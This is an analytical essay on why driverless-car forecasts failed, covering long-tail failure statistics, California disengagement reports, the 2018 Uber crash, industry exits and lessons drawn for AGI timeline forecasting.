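The power-law cars improve greatly at first, because the most common problems cause most of the failures and testers encounter them within days. After that, each tenfold increase in test miles cuts the failure rate by a factor of only 3.2 in the steep case and 2.2 in the gentle one. These cars never reach the sudden success shown in the second column, because rarer situations always remain. Americans report one crash per 526,000 miles of driving. If each failure of the gentle power-law car meant a crash, the car would need about 120 billion test miles to match that rate.

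Anyone who extrapolates from early progress in this pattern will expect too much. A team whose car went from one failure per 1,000 miles to one per 46,000 during its first million miles of testing would have good reason to be excited, but the second million would only take it to about one per 65,000.

Nobody knows the true distribution for driving, but Koopman thinks it is heavy-tailed, meaning that rare situations are so numerous that together they remain a large share of the risk. In *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), he argued that such a distribution could make it impossible to reach acceptable safety only by driving and fixing the failures that occur. In *Three Safety Bins*, a short post from later that year, he wrote that road testing can take a car from "obviously dangerous" to "not obviously dangerous", but that a "safe" car must also handle rare and novel events.

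Eight years later, Koopman's *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* adds two reasons why the arithmetic above is too optimistic. The first is that many rare cases are new combinations of ordinary things. A pedestrian resting a hand on a fixed stop sign looks much like a road worker holding a stop sign on a pole, but a car should stop and then go at the fixed sign, and wait at the worker's sign until the worker turns it round. A training set may contain plenty of people, poles and stop signs but no examples that show this difference. The number of combinations grows quickly, so 10,000 types may be a very low guess.

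The other reason is that a fix may not work. Koopman cites a school district that tried without success to help train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that bad behavior is hard to train away in newer driving software, in which one large network learns the whole task.

The strongest reply is that a car, like a person, needn't have met a situation before to handle it. If what a network learns from one flooded street also helps it with burst water mains and overflowing rivers, a single repair removes many types from the list, and the curve falls much faster than in the table. Optimists and pessimists about the long tail disagree about how far learning carries over in this way, which is an empirical question. Koopman grants that people get by through common sense and noticing when something feels odd, but he doubts that machine learning has much of either.

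A car can also avoid a possible crash in a situation it can't handle by stopping and requesting help, which causes only a delay. Koopman regards the companies' reliance on remote assistance as a tacit admission that they won't catch all the rare cases. It seems fairer to call it a sensible workaround, since the cars don't have to handle every rare case themselves if they can detect when they are in one. But detection is hard too, because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident about unfamiliar inputs, and a car that misreads a scene with complete confidence won't request help.

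As a fleet grows, it encounters rare situations more often, even if the cars don't get worse. Waymo drove 1.2 million miles in California in 2018. At that pace, a situation that occurs once per 10 million miles would come up about every eight years. A fleet that drives a hundred times as many miles a year would encounter it about once a month.

### The march of nines

Drawing on his years at Tesla, Karpathy told Patel in October 2025 that reliability is a "march of nines" in which each nine takes the same amount of work. Each nine cuts the failure rate tenfold. A system that succeeds 90% of the time has its first nine, and he thinks a demonstration is usually at this stage. Getting to 99% takes as much work again, and so does getting from 99% to 99.9%.

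On this model, the demonstration is one step in a series of equal steps, and the number of steps depends on how much harm a failure does. Going from 90% to 99.999% takes four more nines. Karpathy said he didn't know the exact number, but he guessed that his team got through two or three nines in about five years, and he thinks more remain. At that rate, four nines would take about seven to ten years.

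A success rate is useful only if its unit is stated. Success on 99.999% of miles means one failure every 100,000 miles, but if each trip is ten miles long, success on 99.999% of trips means one every million miles. Measured by deaths per mile, American drivers already have almost eight nines of reliability (99.999999%). A car that completes one perfect trip in a friend's neighbourhood could still have most of those nines to gain.

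Cutting the failure rate from 10% to 0.001% is a 10,000-fold reduction, or about 13.3 halvings. That takes about 13 years at one halving a year, and 4.4 years at one every four months. Two forecasters who agree on the starting point, the goal and the steadiness of progress can therefore still differ by almost nine years because they disagree about the halving time. Karpathy's two or three nines in five years means one halving every six to nine months.

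Since a nine is 3.3 halvings, the two models give the same curve as long as a company does the same amount of work every year. They give different curves if the amount of work changes. Under Karpathy's rule, a company that doubles its effort reaches the next nine in half the time, and a company that loses its funding stops improving. Under steady halving, each halving takes a fixed amount of time, which holds only if something keeps changes in effort balanced by changes in how much that effort achieves.

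The power-law table shows how the rule of equal work per nine could fail. In the steep case, each further nine takes a hundred times as many test miles as the company has already driven, and in the gentle case a thousand times as many. The rule would then hold only if larger fleets or useful simulation reduced the work per mile just as quickly. The rule could also fail in the other direction, because a new method that handled thousands of unfamiliar situations at once might add several nines for the work previously needed for one. A forecaster who had carefully measured the work behind the last two nines would then be too pessimistic.

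The failure rate may not keep halving steadily either. If a company that has nearly mastered the suburbs of Phoenix moves to central San Francisco, its failure rate goes back up even though its software has improved. The rate may also have a floor, because better software cannot prevent some crashes, such as those caused by a burst tyre or another driver's recklessness.

Under either model, each additional nine of reliability is harder to verify. By the rule of three, it takes 300,000 miles without a failure to show that a car fails no more than once per 100,000 miles. The next nine takes 3 million miles, and the one after that takes 30 million. Even if each nine requires the same amount of engineering work, a company may wait ten times as long as it did for the previous one to find out whether it succeeded.

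Karpathy bases his rule on his memory of one company and offers no measurements for it. It is still more useful than extrapolating from a demonstration, because a forecaster who applies it has to ask how many nines of reliability the job needs and how long the last one took. He also applies it to software agents, where he thinks a serious mistake can do as much harm as one on the road.

### What California counted

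California requires companies that test self-driving cars on its roads to report their disengagements each year, which gave outsiders an obvious way to measure progress. Waymo's early reports looked like the steady progress that the halving model describes. In 2015 its cars had 0.8 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 1,250 miles, according to Automotive Fleet. The Robot Report gives one every 5,128 miles for 2016. Waymo's own figures are one every 5,595 miles for 2017 and one every 11,017 for 2018.

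Over those three years the rate halved about every eleven and a half months. The next table continues the series to 2025 from different starting points.

| Trend | Improvement | Miles per disengagement it would give in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 to 2016 | Fourfold in a year | Over 1 billion |
| 2016 to 2017 | 9% in a year | 11,000 |
| 2017 to 2018 | Almost double in a year | 1.3 million |
| 2015 to 2018 | Almost ninefold in three years | 1.8 million |

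The actual figure for 2025 was 19,234, according to *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a tally of state data by the advocacy group Consumer Watchdog. The forecast from the three-year trend, which a sensible analyst would have chosen, was off by a factor of about 90. The closest forecast was based on the single worst year, which nobody would have had a good reason to pick.

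Cruise, General Motors' driverless-car company, shows how far off such forecasts could be. According to WonderHowTo's *2016 Disengagement Reports Show Waymo Absolutely Crushing the Competition*, its cars went from a disengagement nearly every mile in December 2015 to one every 380 miles in November 2016. Another two years at that pace would have meant one every 55 million miles, but the best rate in California in 2018 was Waymo's, at one every 11,017 miles. Cruise had presumably been fixing its most common faults first, as we would expect from the power-law model.

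The same article compared Waymo's disengagements with an estimate that American drivers crash once every 165,000 miles, and concluded that the best self-driving cars were about 32 times worse than a person. The comparison doesn't work, because many disengagements don't prevent a crash. But an analyst in 2019 who accepted 165,000 miles as the target and extended Waymo's trend would have predicted that Waymo would reach it in late 2022. By then Waymo had been carrying the public without drivers in Phoenix for two years, so the target evidently had little to do with when a company could start a service.

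The small gain from 11,017 to 19,234 miles per disengagement doesn't prove that Waymo's cars had hardly improved since 2018. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) states that companies need not report disengagements for cars operating under a deployment permit, which allows a commercial service. So as Waymo's software got better, more of its driving was excluded from the figures. Waymo reported 3.3 million test miles for 2025. By mid-2026 it had driven about 150 million miles in Los Angeles and the San Francisco Bay Area with nobody at the wheel, and presumably most of those miles were never included.

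The remaining test miles are likely to be the difficult ones, because companies use testing to work on what their cars can't yet do. In 2019 Waymo wrote that new territory and new skills would bring new disengagements, and that it was seeking out difficult places to drive. A company has an interest in explaining a bad number in advance, but Waymo's point is sound.

Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. In Consumer Watchdog's tally for 2025, the Amazon-owned company Zoox had 20 disengagements in 1.2 million miles, or one every 60,682 miles, which would make its cars three times as reliable as Waymo's. But with only 20 events, chance alone makes anything from one per 39,000 miles to one per 99,000 plausible, and the comparison ignores which streets the cars were on. Nuro, a company working with Uber on a robotaxi, went from one disengagement every 2,044 miles in 2024 to one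 every 646 in 2025. Consumer Watchdog, which was campaigning against an Uber-backed ballot measure at the time, treated this as evidence that the technology wasn't ready. It may have been right, but harder routes or more cautious test drivers could produce the same drop.

Companies also differ in what they report. The blog post *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* calls the number of disengagements "a messy statistic" for that reason, and because some disengagements matter far more than others. The California DMV says it didn't design the reports for comparing companies, although newspapers have used them to rank companies almost from the start.

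In February 2026 the department proposed replacing the disengagement count with measures including hard braking, system failures, vehicles that get stuck and police notices for traffic violations. Companies would report some of these for their commercial services as well as their tests.

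## The stall of 2018 to 2023

In early 2018, most of the dates companies had announced for driverless cars were still at least a year away. Uber had more than 1,000 people working on the technology. In Tempe, Arizona, it had 40 test cars and 254 operators who sat behind the wheel in shifts. On the evening of 18 March, one of those cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road.

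### The crash in Tempe

According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was about 350 feet away and travelling at 45 miles an hour, so an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid her or at least slow down. But the software never identified her as a pedestrian and never predicted her path. Uber's engineers hadn't programmed it to allow for people crossing the road away from a marked crossing. Whenever it reclassified an object, it also stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path.

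By the time the software detected an imminent collision, the car could no longer avoid it. Uber's design left emergency braking in that situation to the operator, who was looking down towards her phone, and her account was streaming a television show. Until the previous autumn, Uber had put two people in each car. Its system also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking. In simulations, the Volvo's braking avoided hitting the pedestrian in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

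The crash involved a common situation, not one from the long tail. Uber's operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from marked crossings, yet the software made no provision for this. Uber later ran a September 2018 version of the software on a simulation of the scene, and it began braking more than four seconds before the original impact, so the fault was fixable. But a company that fixed it only after someone had died was probably a long way from removing its operators.

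Uber stopped all its road tests the next day. It resumed them that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour, and was still testing only on that loop when the NTSB adopted its report in November 2019.

### Waymo's minivans

Waymo kept expanding after the crash. Ten weeks later, it agreed with Fiat Chrysler to add up to 62,000 minivans to its fleet, starting in late 2018. At the time of the agreement, it had received 600. The press release, Stellantis' *FCA US LLC Expands Partnership With Waymo* (2018), also promised a self-driving service for the public later that year. The wording "up to" let Waymo take far fewer minivans, and Fortune (2018) noted that the company gave no details of the terms. The number is best read as a sign of how much demand Waymo hoped to serve.

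The service opened in the Phoenix suburbs that December, on time, but usually with an operator behind the wheel. SiliconANGLE's *Waymo to open its driverless ride-hailing service to the public in Arizona* (2020) mentions reports from August of that year that the cars had trouble with turns and with merging into heavy traffic. In the summer of 2019, Waymo began carrying some passengers without an operator. There were a few hundred of these passengers, according to Bloomberg's *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020), and all had agreed not to discuss their rides in public. Waymo (2020) reported that only 5% to 10% of its rides in 2020 were driverless before it opened the service to everyone on 8 October. Carscoops reported that the driverless area covered 50 square miles.

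Waymo never came near 62,000 minivans. Its whole fleet was about 3,900 cars in June 2026, eight years after the announcement. But the opening in October 2020 was a real change, because the cars no longer carried the human supervisor who had made earlier tests hard to interpret. In December 2022, Waymo opened a round-the-clock driverless route between downtown Phoenix and an airport train station (Waymo, 2022).

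Meanwhile, the carmakers' target dates of 2019 to 2021 passed. Ford had expected to bring Level 4 driving "broadly to market" by 2021, according to Just Auto.

### Uber, Lyft and Argo leave

In December 2020, two months after the Phoenix opening, Uber sold its self-driving unit to Aurora, a start-up run by a former head of Google's project. *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (Chapman and Hull, 2020) reported that the unit was burning about $500 million a year and that Uber's investors had been pressing the company for months to reconsider. As part of the deal, Uber also invested $400 million in Aurora and received a 26% stake. A year earlier, Toyota, its supplier Denso and the investor SoftBank had bought into the unit at a valuation of $7.25 billion, according to Debevoise (2020), the law firm that advised Toyota. The sale to Aurora implied a value of $4 billion, according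 to *Uber sells autonomous car division to Aurora Technologies* (Silicon Republic, 2020), citing Reuters.

Lyft, Uber's main American rival, followed in April 2021. It sold its 300-person unit to a Toyota subsidiary for $550 million and expected to save $100 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lyft to sell autonomous-driving unit in $550-million Toyota deal* (2021). Lyft had decided to let other companies build driverless cars, but it still expected customers to hail them through its app by 2023.

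At about the same time, Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen jointly controlled, was considering a stock-market listing. Eighteen months later its owners shut it down. Argo had more than 2,000 workers and could find no other investors (Naughton and Raymunt, 2022, *Ford and Volkswagen pull the plug on robocar unit Argo AI*). Ford wrote off $2.7 billion. On Ford's *Third Quarter 2022 Earnings Conference Call* (2022), chief executive Jim Farley told investors that the industry had by one estimate put more than $100 billion into Level 4 driving, and that "no one has defined a profitable business model at scale". Ford's finance chief thought a return would take more than five years. Ford moved its money and several hundred of Argo's staff to driver assistance.

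### Cruise

General Motors kept investing for longer. It bought Cruise in 2016 and put more than $10 billion into it, according to Reuters' *GM to exit loss-making Cruise robotaxi business* (2024). Unlike Argo, Cruise launched a public driverless service. It began charging for rides in part of San Francisco in 2022, and in August 2023 California regulators allowed both Cruise and Waymo to charge for rides throughout the city at any hour.

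That October another vehicle hit a pedestrian in San Francisco, and a Cruise car then dragged the injured person along the road. Associated Press' *GM to retreat from robotaxis* (2024) reports that the state's utilities commission alleged Cruise had covered up details of the crash for more than two weeks, that regulators suspended Cruise's licence to run driverless cars, and that the company lost most of its leaders and cut about a quarter of its staff. The suspension came within weeks of the crash and applied only to Cruise, while Waymo's cars kept running on the same streets. The timing and scope suggest that the crash was a more likely cause than residents' objections, which did exist and to which Dong and colleagues attributed the loss of robotaxi licences in the city.

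GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, as Cruise was resuming operations, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. GM had once counted on $50 billion of revenue from Cruise as part of its plan to double in size by 2030. GM (2024) cited the time and money it would take to expand, as well as "an increasingly competitive robotaxi market". Ford had left in 2022 because nobody had made a business of driverless cars, but by 2024 GM's rivals seemed to be making one, which was part of why GM left.

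### How much the field shrank

Uber and Lyft gave up work that had together cost them about $600 million a year. GM expected to save another $1 billion a year by closing Cruise's taxi business, according to IoT World Today. Spending across the industry presumably fell by less than $1.6 billion a year, because Aurora and Toyota continued much of the work they had bought. Farley's $100 billion is even less precise. It matches the estimate by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, but both may come from the same widely repeated figure, so the match doesn't make it more reliable.

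Share prices give a clearer picture. Aurora's shares had lost some 80% of their value in 2022 by the time Argo closed. That month Intel listed Mobileye, a supplier it owned, at less than half the $50 billion it had hoped for, as Naughton and Raymunt reported. Part of the decline was general, since the technology-heavy Nasdaq index had lost about 30% over the same months, but driverless-car shares fell much further. Their high valuations were also recent. The Uber deal had valued Aurora at $10 billion in December 2020, up from a little over $3 billion the year before, and only part of the increase came from adding Uber's unit. Investors were therefore still bidding up the surviving companies after several of the announced dates had passed.

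Uber and Lyft left the field while total corporate investment in AI was still rising to its 2021 peak, so their exits are harder to blame on a general downturn than Argo's closure in 2022, when investment began a two-year fall. A forecaster who looked only at 2022 could reasonably have blamed that downturn for the problems in driverless cars.

The number of cars that companies were testing in California rose from about 400 in 2018 to about 1,500 in 2022. This count reflects how much effort companies were making and is weak evidence of how well the cars drove, but it suggests that funders had not abandoned the field.

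Of the three kinds of stall, the one in deployment came first. Between 2018 and 2021 the cars fell years behind the announced dates, although Waymo's service kept growing slowly. Investment contracted later, most sharply in 2022. Capability doesn't seem to have stalled, at least at Waymo, the leading company, which went from needing operators on most trips to running a public service without them two years before Argo's owners gave up. Anyone judging the technology by share prices would have been most confident around 2021 and least confident in late 2022, although the best cars were better by then than they had ever been.

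### Regulation, the pandemic, cost and trust

The delay might have had little to do with how well the cars drove. Regulation, the pandemic, the price of the cars, or public fear after crashes might have caused it instead. The dates help distinguish between these explanations.

Regulation is the easiest explanation to test, because Arizona had so little of it. Under a 2015 governor's order, a company could run a car with nobody inside without applying for permission, as long as someone elsewhere could direct the car if necessary. From March 2018, companies running empty cars had to send the state a written statement that the cars met certain conditions, but the state had no process for checking it. Federal regulators offered only voluntary guidance. The NTSB listed the state's insufficient oversight among the factors that contributed to the Tempe crash. Yet Waymo kept operators in its cars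 for at least 90% of its Arizona rides until October 2020.

California was stricter, but there too Waymo had permission well before it used it. In October 2018 the state allowed the company to test cars without operators near its headquarters in Silicon Valley. Waymo didn't give driverless rides in San Francisco, even to its own staff, until March 2022. That December it applied for the last permit it needed to charge for such rides, and it waited about eight months for approval. Regulators therefore account for some months of delay in San Francisco and for Cruise's disappearance from the streets in 2023, but not for the missed dates of 2019 to 2021.

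The pandemic began in March 2020, after the earliest dates had already passed, but it helps explain when Uber and Lyft left the field. AFP's *Lyft to sell autonomous driving unit to Toyota for $550 mn* (2021) linked both sales to the collapse in ride-hailing, and a company losing its ordinary revenue will naturally scrutinize a project that earns none. But the cost and length of Uber's project worried its investors regardless of the pandemic, and Lyft sold when demand was already recovering.

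The pandemic both hindered and helped Waymo. The company had to fit barriers between the front and back seats before it could bring back rides with operators, which limited the area it could serve. But the pandemic also made cars with no driver more attractive. The Nation Thailand's *Waymo to launch fully driverless service to the public* (2020) reported that efforts to limit contact between people had found "a welcoming audience". Waymo made its biggest advance in the middle of the pandemic, so the pandemic was probably not the main obstacle.

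Cost is a better explanation, but only for the later years. Farley told investors that reliable, cheap sensors did not yet exist. But Google's first laser scanners cost about $75,000 each, and by 2017 Waymo had cut the price by roughly 90%. More importantly, a robotaxi is supposed to make money by saving the driver's wages, so cheaper cars would not have given companies a viable business until they could run the cars without operators. In Tempe, Uber employed more than six operators for every car.

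Once Waymo had removed the safety drivers, the price of each car mattered a great deal, which probably helps explain why the company didn't expand quickly from Phoenix to other cities. Cost may also help explain Ford's decision to stop funding Argo AI. A carmaker that could immediately sell driver assistance to millions of customers had little reason to spend billions more on taxis that might not make a profit for years.

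The consequences of crashes fell mostly on the companies responsible, though crashes could have destroyed the public's trust in self-driving cars generally. After the death in Tempe, Arizona's governor suspended Uber's right to test but not Waymo's, and Waymo announced its 62,000 minivans ten weeks later. Waymo said it had a long waiting list when it opened its driverless service in 2020. The people on the list weren't typical of the public, but there were more than enough of them to fill the cars. Similarly, in San Francisco in 2023, Cruise lost its licence and Waymo kept its own. Mistrust does explain a good deal about Cruise, but the issue was whether regulators could trust the company's account of the crash.

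A simpler explanation fits the dates best. Until about 2020 even the leading company's cars could not drive reliably enough without an operator, and after that they were too expensive for the fleet to grow quickly. Some of the evidence for the unreliability is direct, such as the reported trouble with merging in 2018 and Uber's failure to allow for people crossing the road. The rest comes from ruling out the alternatives. Executives also said the problem was hard. Ford's head of technology called a taxi for dense city streets "harder than putting a man on the moon", but someone closing a failed project has an obvious motive to say so. The dates alone don't show whether the hand-built software of the time caused the unreliability.

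### A shakeout

Reporters who covered the exits mostly described them in business terms. Chapman and Hull wrote of a "sector-wide reckoning" in 2020, Naughton and Raymunt wrote of deflated expectations in 2022, and Transport Topics described an earlier "shakeout" that Cruise had survived. Mitchell raised the possibility of another winter in 2021, but she was writing about AI as a whole.

"Shakeout" seems the right word, because many driverless-car engineers moved to other companies with similar aims, and the money became concentrated in fewer companies. Uber's engineers went to Aurora, Lyft's to Toyota, and some of Argo's to Ford's own driver-assistance team. Amazon bought Zoox in 2020, and Waymo raised $2.25 billion early that year and another $2.5 billion in June 2021, two months after Lyft sold its unit. In the AI winters, by contrast, funders lost interest in whole lines of research,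 and many researchers had to find other work.

Not everyone who left the field had decided that the technology would fail. On the day Ford announced Argo's closure, Farley told investors that the company still believed in Level 4 driving, but said, "We won't necessarily have to create that technology ourselves."

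## What forecasters of general AI concluded during the stall

In May 2019, when most of the carmakers' target dates were still ahead, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *AGI Has Been Delayed* that if driverless cars were decades away, AGI had to be too, because a machine with human-level general intelligence could drive at least as well as a person. Over the next four years, other forecasters disagreed about how much the delay in driverless cars meant for AGI timelines.

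### Driving as a lower bound

Brooks's argument has four steps:

1. A machine with AGI could drive a car on ordinary roads as well as a person can.
2. AGI therefore can't arrive before a machine that drives that well.
3. Such a machine is 30 to 50 years away.
4. AGI is therefore at least 30 to 50 years away.

The logic is sound. Some readers objected that driving might require AGI, or that cities could get driverless cars sooner by altering their roads. Brooks agreed about the roads but thought neither objection affected his argument, because he claimed only that AGI includes the ability to drive on roads as they are. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject the first step or the third.

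The first step depends on what counts as AGI. Brooks meant a machine with the full range of human abilities, which by definition includes driving. Many forecasters would accept a system that could do any job a person can do remotely. Such a system might still be too slow, or need too large a computer, to steer a car through traffic, so AGI in this sense doesn't require solving driving first.

For the third step, Brooks relied on an article in The Ringer (2019). It quoted Chris Urmson, who had led Google's car project and now ran Aurora, as expecting driverless cars to join the roads slowly "over the next 30 to 50 years." Brooks gave the figure extra weight because Urmson, an enthusiast with a company to build, had no reason to exaggerate the wait.

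But Urmson gave many interviews at the time, and his fuller answers change what the figure means. In one, preserved as The Verge Today's *How long will it take to phase in driverless cars*, he expected small-scale deployments within five years, followed by a phase-in over 30 to 50 years. Velodyne Lidar, a maker of laser scanners, published an interview containing nearly the same sentence. Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* reports on a third interview, from Slate, which includes a separate date for the first few cities.

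| What Urmson was dating | His estimate in 2019 | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| Small-scale deployments | Within 5 years | By 2024 |
| A handful of cities and towns | 5 to 10 years | 2024 to 2029 |
| Driverless cars everywhere | 30 to 50 years | 2049 to 2069 |

The long estimate is about replacing a country's cars, which would take decades even with perfect software because manufacturers have to build the new cars and people keep their old ones for years. The lower bound depends on when any machine can first drive wherever a person can, and Urmson didn't give a date for that. When a reader showed Brooks several of these quotations, none of which mentions Level 5, he answered that the reader was "mining words" and that Urmson clearly meant Level 5 was 30 to 50 years off.

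The bound means that AGI can't be more likely than human-level driving to have arrived by a given year. Someone who gives such driving a 20% chance by 2035 can't consistently give AGI, in Brooks's full sense, a 30% chance by then. A forecaster can remove the inconsistency by changing either number. If the reasons for the 30% are good, the estimate for driving should go up, since an AGI built in 2034 would be able to drive. The bound therefore justifies a later AGI forecast only if the evidence about driving is better than the evidence about AGI, and a guess about how long a phase-in would take was poor evidence about what machines would be able to do.

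Even if Urmson had meant Level 5, the argument would not have supported all of Brooks's conclusions. It would have counted against the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected human-level AI by 2029, and against the 37% of respondents at a 2018 conference who expected it within five to ten years. But Brooks also called a group of 18 experts "wildly optimistic", though their average date for AGI was about 2099, three decades after the end of Urmson's range. The argument gives only a lower bound on the date of AGI, and 2099 is already later than that bound. To conclude that 2099 is too early, Brooks also had to believe that driving is much easier than the rest of what people do.

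His short-term forecasts were good. He correctly predicted that Tesla would have no driverless taxis at the end of 2020, when Musk was talking of a million, and rightly dismissed the idea that the industry would have tens of thousands of cars without safety drivers by 2021.

Brooks later drew a looser comparison between self-driving cars and AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024), he wrote that the 2023 hubris about ChatGPT as a step towards AGI was similar to the hubris about driverless cars when he first made his predictions with dates attached. This is an outside-view argument based on similar excitement. It is a fair reason to discount headlines, but people were also excited about smartphones, which succeeded.

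### Easy for people, hard for machines

Many sceptics believed that driving is one of the easier things to automate. In 2023 Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called driving "child's play" compared with AGI, and pointed out that people have taught orangutans, rats and goldfish to drive simple vehicles. If they are right, a long delay in automating driving implies a longer delay for nearly everything else.

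Moravec's paradox is the best reason to doubt them. Hans Moravec, a roboticist, wrote in 1988 that computers could fairly easily match adults at intelligence tests or draughts, but could hardly match a one-year-old at perceiving and moving. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have had to perceive and move for something like a billion years, and the brain does both so well that people don't notice the work involved. Deliberate reasoning is recent and less developed by comparison. People therefore find seeing effortless and algebra difficult, and wrongly expect the same to be true of machines. A goldfish that steers towards a target relies on these evolved abilities, so its success is weak evidence of how hard the task is for an engineer who has to start from nothing.

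In July 2023, Paul Christiano wrote about the bets he had lost on driverless cars and used the paradox to question how tasks are ranked by difficulty of automation. He argued that people evolved to be very good at perceiving the world and reacting quickly, so driving might be as hard to automate as engineering or science, or harder. He denied that this was an after-the-fact excuse, since researchers had stopped assuming that perception was easy well before 2016.

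Mitchell argued in her 2021 paper that four fallacies lead to overconfident AI forecasts. One is the assumption that tasks that are easy for people will be easy for machines. Her recent example is a 2016 rule of thumb from Andrew Ng, a deep-learning researcher who was then Baidu's chief scientist. Ng suggested that AI could automate, then or soon after, almost any mental task that takes a person less than a second. The same year, he expected driverless cars by 2019. His rule seems to fit driving, because most of what a driver does takes less than a second. But a driver who makes one such judgement every second makes 3,600 an hour, so software that got 99.9% of them right would still make three or four mistakes an hour.

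The other three fallacies fit the driving forecasts less well. One is to see each success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence. The engineer Stuart Dreyfus compared this to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the moon. Carmakers did mistake a good demonstration for a sign that little work remained, but they were promising a self-driving car, not general intelligence. If success at driving would not have brought AGI much closer, it is hard to see why a delay in driving should have pushed it much further away, unless both faced the same obstacle.

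Mitchell takes another fallacy, the "wishful mnemonic", from Drew McDermott. In 1976 McDermott complained about programmers who named a piece of code "UNDERSTAND" and then believed that it understood. He advised them to call it "G0034" and see whether they could still convince anyone that it did. The same complaint applies to Tesla's product names, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving. Those names may well have misled buyers, but they can't be the reason Ford and Volkswagen missed their target dates.

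The last fallacy she identifies is that intelligence resides entirely in the brain and could do without a body. Driverless cars are an odd example of this, because they have sensors and move about in the physical world. If a body is what AI lacks, cars should have had an advantage over chatbots, but chatbots improved faster.

Mitchell shows that people had often been overconfident about AI, but not that these fallacies made the carmakers overconfident. Financial incentives are a simpler explanation for much of what the carmakers announced. Her examples also show that Moravec's paradox, though a good reason not to assume that driving is easy, is a poor guide to which task machines will master next. In 2021 she listed carrying on a conversation among the things that had turned out hardest for machines, along with walking down a crowded pavement. Less than two years later, 100 million people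 were conversing with ChatGPT.

### A missing algorithm or slow feedback

Unlike Mitchell, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put a probability on their conclusion. They wrote their essay in mid-2023 for an Open Philanthropy contest on the chance of AGI by 2043. They defined AGI as AI that does nearly all valuable human work for $25 an hour or less, and listed ten things that would have to happen to reach it. The delay in self-driving cars is mainly relevant to the first, inventing the necessary algorithms.

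They argued that driving is far easier than AGI, yet companies had spent a decade and about $100 billion on it, using modern hardware and machine learning, and still had no reliable driver. They reasoned that methods that can't manage driving can't manage AGI, so "something fundamental is missing on the algorithm side." They put the chance that researchers would find it by 2043 at 60%.

Forecasters also pointed to cases besides cars. Geoffrey Hinton, whose group built AlexNet, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would do the job better within five years, or possibly ten. By 2023 American regulators had approved about 200 algorithms for radiology, but radiologists were in short supply. Two-legged robots controlled by neural networks still walked badly. A project to simulate a worm that has only 302 nerve cells had missed its leaders' target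 dates of 2014 and 2020.

Four cases make a better reference class than one, but Allyn-Feuer and Sanders picked these four from tasks that were still unsolved, so the class contains only disappointments. Elsewhere in the essay they name image recognition, Go and protein structure as fields in which small teams made astonishing progress. A forecaster who put all seven in one class would conclude that deep learning succeeds quickly at some tasks and slowly at others, and would want to know how those tasks differ.

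The essay's answer is feedback, and it is a good one. AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, played 44 million games in nine hours. Each move cost almost nothing, and a simple calculation determined the winner. Playing those games one at a time, at an hour each, would have taken about 5,000 years. A car has to gather much of its experience at the speed of traffic, and its mistakes are expensive and can injure people. Companies use simulators to provide more experience, but a simulator is only as good as its model of the real world, and an accurate model of how people behave in traffic is a large part of what the car needs to learn.

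Slow feedback weakens the case for a missing algorithm, because it can explain much of the delay by itself. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply that teenagers learn to drive without 5,000 years of practice, so driving programs still lack the ability to learn from little experience. That seems right, but a program that needs a lot of practice can still succeed where it can get that practice quickly, as in writing code that a computer can run and check within seconds. If slow feedback explains the delay in driving, the delay is evidence about jobs in which practice is slow and mistakes do serious harm, and the essay is right that there are a great many of those.

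A bigger problem for their argument is a footnote in which they said they would not have been surprised if self-driving succeeded commercially before 2030. One of them regularly rode in Cruise's cars and found them marvellous compared with those of a few years earlier. If the cars could succeed without the missing algorithm, their delay was weak evidence that AGI needs one.

Driverless cars also matter less to the forecast than their space in the essay suggests. A reader could reject everything it says about them and still put the chance of AGI by 2043 below 2%. Multiplying the essay's ten probabilities gives 0.4%. Raising the probability for algorithms from 60% to 100% would give about 0.7%, and also raising the probability that AI learns jobs faster than people do from 40% to 100% would give 1.7%. Most of the pessimism comes from the other eight steps, above all a 16% chance that running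 such a system becomes cheap enough.

### Ten cities by July 2023

In 2016, Christiano made about a dozen bets at even odds that driverless cars would be open to the public in ten American cities by July 2023. He put the probability at 60% in April 2016, at 50% to 60% in mid-2017, and below 50% by 2018. When the bets came due, he thought Phoenix was the first city that might have met the terms, and not until 2022.

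Looking back, he thought the evidence available in 2016 had justified a probability of 30% to 40%, and that 10% would have been about as unreasonable as 60%. By 2023 the technology and the law had advanced enough for driverless services to exist, so when a tenth city would get one depended on chance events such as the pandemic.

A lost bet is only modest evidence about whose forecasts to trust. Someone who said 60% in 2016 gave a 40% chance to what happened, and someone who said 10% gave it a 90% chance. The outcome therefore favours the sceptic by 90 to 40, or a little over two to one. Making the bet a dozen times doesn't strengthen the evidence, because all the bets depended on nearly the same event. Christiano decided to put somewhat more trust in sceptical starting estimates, and added that his other AI predictions had missed about equally often in both directions.

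He listed five lessons. He thought that sceptics deserved a little more trust, that the experts had been less optimistic than people later claimed, and that driving might be a hard problem. He also thought that the gap in reliability between a pretty good system and one good enough to use is much bigger than it looks to an outsider, and he expected to see such gaps throughout machine learning. But he thought it a mistake to conclude from driving alone that reliability would hold back every other use of AI.

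His reason was that driving, even among human jobs, is known for depending on vigilance. Most minutes at the wheel are easy, but drivers must avoid mistakes in the rare dangerous ones while making a long series of snap judgements that nobody can check first. Software engineers can reconsider their work, test it and fix the errors they find. He argued that in work like theirs, exceptional moments are more often chances to do something valuable than to cause a disaster.

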